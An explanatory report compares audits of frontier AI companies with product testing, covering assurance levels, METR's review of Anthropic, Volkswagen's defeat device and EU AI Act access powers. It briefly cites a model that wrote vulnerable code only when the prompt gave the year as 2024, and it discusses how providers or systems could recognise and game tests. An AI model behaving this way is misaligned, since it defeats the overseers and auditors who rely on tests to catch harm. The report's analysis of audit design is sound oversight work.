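In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced AI companies. Each level includes the access auditors get at the levels below it. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Access | Duration and cost | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with some filters on or off; a few internal documents; written statements by the company | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
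| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; incident records; interviews across the company | Months at least; $1 million or more | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring; compromised chips |
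| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several teams | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They concede that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

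An audit based only on aggregated data would fall below AAL-1, because the auditor can't query the model. Black-box tests are the core of AAL-1, but outsiders with ordinary accounts would fall short of it because they can't test the model with its filters off and have no internal documents.

Proofs are harder to place on this scale. Brundage and colleagues use proofs of training at AAL-3, and attestation and cryptographic logs at AAL-4. But the insurer's proof that its model made at most 25 errors on 500 cases would not lift an audit to either level, because the levels mainly describe how much of a company an auditor can vouch for and how much deceit the audit could withstand. The proof makes cheating on that one calculation practically impossible, which interviews could not do, but it provides no evidence about the insurer's other models. An audit report that relies on proofs should therefore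 state both the audit's level and exactly what the proofs cover.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one of the deepest outside examinations of an AI company so far. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

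Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised it. The main statistical evidence was a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

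Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed this evidence and whether its own findings depended on it. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

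Readers can verify fairly little of this. They can see how much METR's choices change the estimate, and they can check whether released models' scores on public benchmarks show a similar trend. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee that the company broadly agrees with the findings, but this is weak confirmation because METR had worked from Anthropic's data. Readers largely have to trust METR on the scores of unreleased models and the case for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, but readers can't weigh that opinion against evidence that Anthropic removed.

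METR's access revealed information that readers of Anthropic's own reports could not have seen. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

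METR faced both redactions, which hide evidence the evaluator has seen, and limits on its own work. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and partway through the review it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. A financial auditor would treat dropping that check as a scope limitation. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the question, so its report contains no finding on it. METR also neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

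The assessment resembles AAL-2 in its length and interviews, but METR did not run its own tests on those models. Even an AAL-2 audit assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. After an earlier review of Anthropic, in 2025, METR warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR staff were starting to receive access similar to an employee's. This access could make gaming harder, but Anthropic still grants it voluntarily.

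Financial auditors don't publish their working papers either, but in the US the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms and can demand the papers behind an opinion. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, and at AAL-3 an overseer would receive every unredacted report.

METR's assessment has no such second reader. On 4 December, Anthropic refused the Commons committee's request for the unredacted version, and White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to Parliament in confidence. Byrne asked for a copy by 11 December. The committee would probably need technical advisers to use it.

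METR's independence also depends partly on Anthropic's goodwill. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to AI companies. A financial auditor can lose a client by being too critical, but the next auditor will have the same legal right to see the client's financial records.

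## Comparison with product testing and certification

Product regulators rarely ask for a manufacturer's internal records. They test products such as kettles and cars and judge them by what they do. An outside auditor who can't see inside an AI system has to judge it the same way. However, this method relies on features of kettles and cars that AI systems mostly lack, and it has sometimes failed even for cars.

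### How a product gets approved

Before selling a new model in the EU, a carmaker needs type approval, which has three stages:

1. The carmaker submits a specimen, and a laboratory tests it against a published standard. To pass the brake test, a car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 metres.
2. The authority that approved the specimen checks that the factory is still making cars that match it.
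3. Authorities test cars that are already on sale, which is called market surveillance.

A kettle manufacturer can usually declare, without outside testing, that its kettle meets EU safety rules, but authorities can still take one off the shelf and test it.

Engineers can learn a lot from a few brake tests because physics lets them predict how the brakes will behave in conditions they didn't test. A car that stops within 70 metres from 100 km/h needs far less distance from 50 km/h, and sound brakes don't suddenly fail at some speed in between. Every car of that type has the same parts, drivers use brakes in a limited number of ways, and the brakes change little until someone replaces them.

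Software updates can now change even how well a car brakes. In 2018 the magazine *Consumer Reports* found that Tesla's Model 3 took 152 feet to stop from 60 mph. Tesla sent out an update over the internet, and the same car then stopped in 133 feet. Another update could make the car more dangerous without any change to the brake hardware.

A general-purpose AI system fails nearly all of these conditions. People use the same model to write code and to ask about medicines, so no standard could list all its uses. No physical law lets auditors infer how a model will behave in cases they haven't tested, as shown by the model that wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when the year was 2024. The provider can also change the system overnight, so Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

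The only stage that is easier for AI is the second, checking that copies match the tested version. Factory inspectors have to sample cars because no two are exactly alike, but every copy of a file of weights should be identical, and an inspector can confirm this by comparing hashes. Testing a narrow AI system can also be much more like testing a kettle. If an insurer froze its model and always used the same form for its cases, test results would stay informative for longer, at least until the mix of cases changed.

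### The Volkswagen emissions case

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel car emissions on American roads. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers, wrote that the university had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, and that "serendipity played a major role" in what followed.

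Regulators normally tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed pattern of speeds. Engineers instead drove three cars on motorways, in cities and up and down mountains, with a portable analyser connected to the exhaust. Their study, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), compared the results with the US limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), 0.043 grams per kilometre.

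| Car | Laboratory result | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, well under half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not part of the laboratory comparison | Within the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain route |

The engineers could rule out several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. The engines were already warm, which normally lowers emissions. When the engineers ran the portable analyser alongside the laboratory's equipment on car B, the analyser read 0.015 g/km and the laboratory's equipment read 0.018, so the analyser was not reading too high. They also drove car B nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. The car averaged six times the limit on that drive but met the limit on flat stretches at a steady speed.

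Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers, and they warned against generalising from three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the engines in the two worst performers as Volkswagen's. California's air regulator investigated the discrepancy. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a supposed fix, but the regulator's retests found only limited improvement. In September 2015, while US regulators were refusing to approve its next diesel models, Volkswagen admitted that its software detected tests. The software, installed in about 11 million cars worldwide, recognised tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. It ran the emissions controls fully only when it recognised a test.

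ICCT (2014) analysed 97 road trips by 15 diesel cars and described a European Commission working group that was already preparing to add road tests to type approval. In 2017, the EU began requiring road tests for new car types, in addition to laboratory tests. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. After the scandal, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add tests they could not predict.

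Volkswagen was probably not the only offender. In a later review of European diesels built before the road tests began, ICCT found "suspicious" NOx levels in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages, using thresholds it had devised to identify likely cheating. The West Virginia laboratory also tested another carmaker's diesels. Besch, Chalagalla and Carder reported in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars* that 2015 Jeeps emitted 4 to 8 times the limit in town and country driving, and Ram 1500 pickups reached about 25 times the limit on motorways.

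The engineers found the gap without seeing any source code. They needed ordinary cars, an instrument the manufacturer did not control, and conditions the software did not treat as a test. An AI auditor can come fairly close to this setup with ordinary customer accounts and records from users. The Llama 4 Maverick mismatch was discovered in a similar way.

However, Volkswagen could not watch the engineers drive, whereas an AI provider receives every query on its own servers and can look for patterns typical of an auditor. Emissions can also be measured in grams, while someone has to judge whether an AI system's answer is wrong. The road tests revealed the discrepancy but could not show its cause, which Volkswagen admitted 16 months after the engineers' report.

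### Gambling machines, where regulators read the code

Regulators of slot machines usually examine the software itself, because testing from the outside takes too long. Nevada requires a machine to return at least 75% of the money bet, on average. Suppose the standard deviation of a single payout is ten times the bet, because a few large prizes make up much of the total. To estimate the return to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, an inspector would have to play about 3.8 million times, which would take almost nine months of continuous play at ten plays a minute. An inspector with the code and the table of prizes can calculate the return exactly.

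The manufacturer of a gambling machine gives the machine's source code to the regulator or to an approved laboratory. The laboratory reads the code, compiles it, and checks that the result matches the program the manufacturer wants to sell. It then records a hash of the approved program. Inspectors can later visit a casino, calculate the hash of the program inside a machine, and compare it with the recorded hash.

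A US lottery fraud shows why the second check matters. Eddie Tipton, the security director of an association that served state lotteries, added code to computers that picked the winning numbers. The code let him predict the draw on three dates a year, if certain other conditions were met. Investigators said he installed it on one machine after an outside firm had audited that machine. Statistical tests on any other date would have found nothing. Comparing hashes before each draw could have exposed the change, if someone other than Tipton had done it.

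A commitment to an AI model's weights could serve the same purpose as the hash comparison without revealing the weights. The regulator would keep the commitment to the approved model and require the provider to show that its live system matched. An inspector can open a slot machine, but an AI model usually runs on a remote server, so the regulator would also need an attestation or a proof of inference.

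The commitment can't replace the code review, because a hash doesn't show whether the approved program is fair. A zero-knowledge proof could partly make up for this by establishing one stated property, such as an error rate on 500 cases, but a person reading the code may notice a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Even with full disclosure, an AI regulator would learn less than a gambling regulator does, since nobody can read billions of weights the way an engineer reads a table of prizes.

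### What EU law lets authorities see

The EU AI Act borrows much of its structure from product law. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, and providers have to show through a conformity assessment that their systems meet them. According to *Article 43*, part of the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas on the high-risk list, including hiring. In this respect, the Act treats a hiring tool more like a kettle than like a car. The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, where an outside certifier, called a notified body, may have to be involved. The insurer's model would probably not count as high-risk, because the list's insurance entry covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies, not decisions about payments.

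Authorities can see quite different things depending on the type of system.

| Who examines it | What kind of system | What they can obtain | When they can look inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body | High-risk systems that need outside certification | Documents, datasets and further tests | It can see the trained model and its parameters once all other reasonable means have failed |
| National market surveillance authority | High-risk systems on the market | Documents and datasets | It can see source code if it meets two conditions |
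| The EU's AI Office | Systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms, with some exceptions | The same, plus inspections of business premises in the EU | It can order access to the system and explanations of it |
| European Commission, through the AI Office | General-purpose models | Documents and direct access to the model | It can demand source code and weights for an evaluation |

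The European Commission's text of *Article 74* sets two conditions for access to source code. The authority must need the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and it must have exhausted testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Under *Annex VII*, notified bodies similarly start with documents and datasets, can ask the provider for more tests or run their own, and turn to the model's parameters last. They must also assess any change that could affect the system's compliance.

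General EU product law lets authorities buy samples under a cover identity, and Article 74 of the AI Act lets them use this power remotely. For a chatbot that anyone can sign up for, this seems to permit covert tests under normal conditions. The power is less useful for a hiring tool that only employers can run.

The Act gives the Commission much stronger access to general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate a model either because the provider's documents are insufficient or to investigate risks to the EU as a whole, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. Under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand the weights, access to the servers that host the model, and anything else the provider's employees can access. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluation where necessary, which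 would help keep the test questions secret.

These powers over general-purpose models have been in force since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, and the Commission's detailed rules followed eight days later. The requirements for high-risk systems were also due to apply from 2 August, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

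Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company can also keep selling new units of the same "type and model". These rules suit a machine with a fixed design, but a provider that updates its AI model every month has a reason to describe each update as minor.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

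A US order asks AI companies to let the government preview powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that the government had settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

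The White House did not immediately disclose what it would measure or how it would report the results. Its framework for testing AI models was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Keeping some details of a test secret makes it harder to game. Volkswagen could program its cars to recognise the laboratory test because every step of it was public. But the emissions limit was public too, so a university could show that the cars exceeded it. Secrecy about the exact hacking tasks protects the US tests from similar gaming, but the criteria and results are also secret, so outsiders cannot judge what a pass means. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

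### Whether testing outcomes is enough

Supporters of outcome standards can point out that an emissions limit lets engineers choose how to meet it. Cars B and C used the same kind of exhaust treatment, but only car B exceeded the limit on most routes, so an inspector who approved cars for having the right equipment would have passed both. Outcome standards also protect trade secrets and don't go out of date whenever the technology changes. For AI, supporters can also argue that tools for examining weights have so far not reliably found more faults than good questioning.

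The case for inspection is strongest when a failure would be very rare and very serious. Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure of an aircraft system per billion flight hours. Under the 3/*n* rule for clean test results, demonstrating this by flying would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Regulators therefore also examine how the manufacturer designed, reviewed and tested the software. Brundage and colleagues want comparable access to AI companies, and note that companies in other industries already share sensitive information with product-testing laboratories under controlled terms.

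Which side is right probably depends on the claim. An auditor can measure the insurer's approval gap or its chatbot's disclosure rate from outside, as long as the tests reach the live system, and errors there usually do limited harm that can be corrected. A claim that a model will not help someone build a biological weapon needs more than clean test results, because a failure that happens only once could still do irreversible harm. But an AI regulator would learn little from the weights alone. The company's records of training, failed internal tests and release decisions are likely to be more useful, and they are much closer to what an aviation regulator examines.
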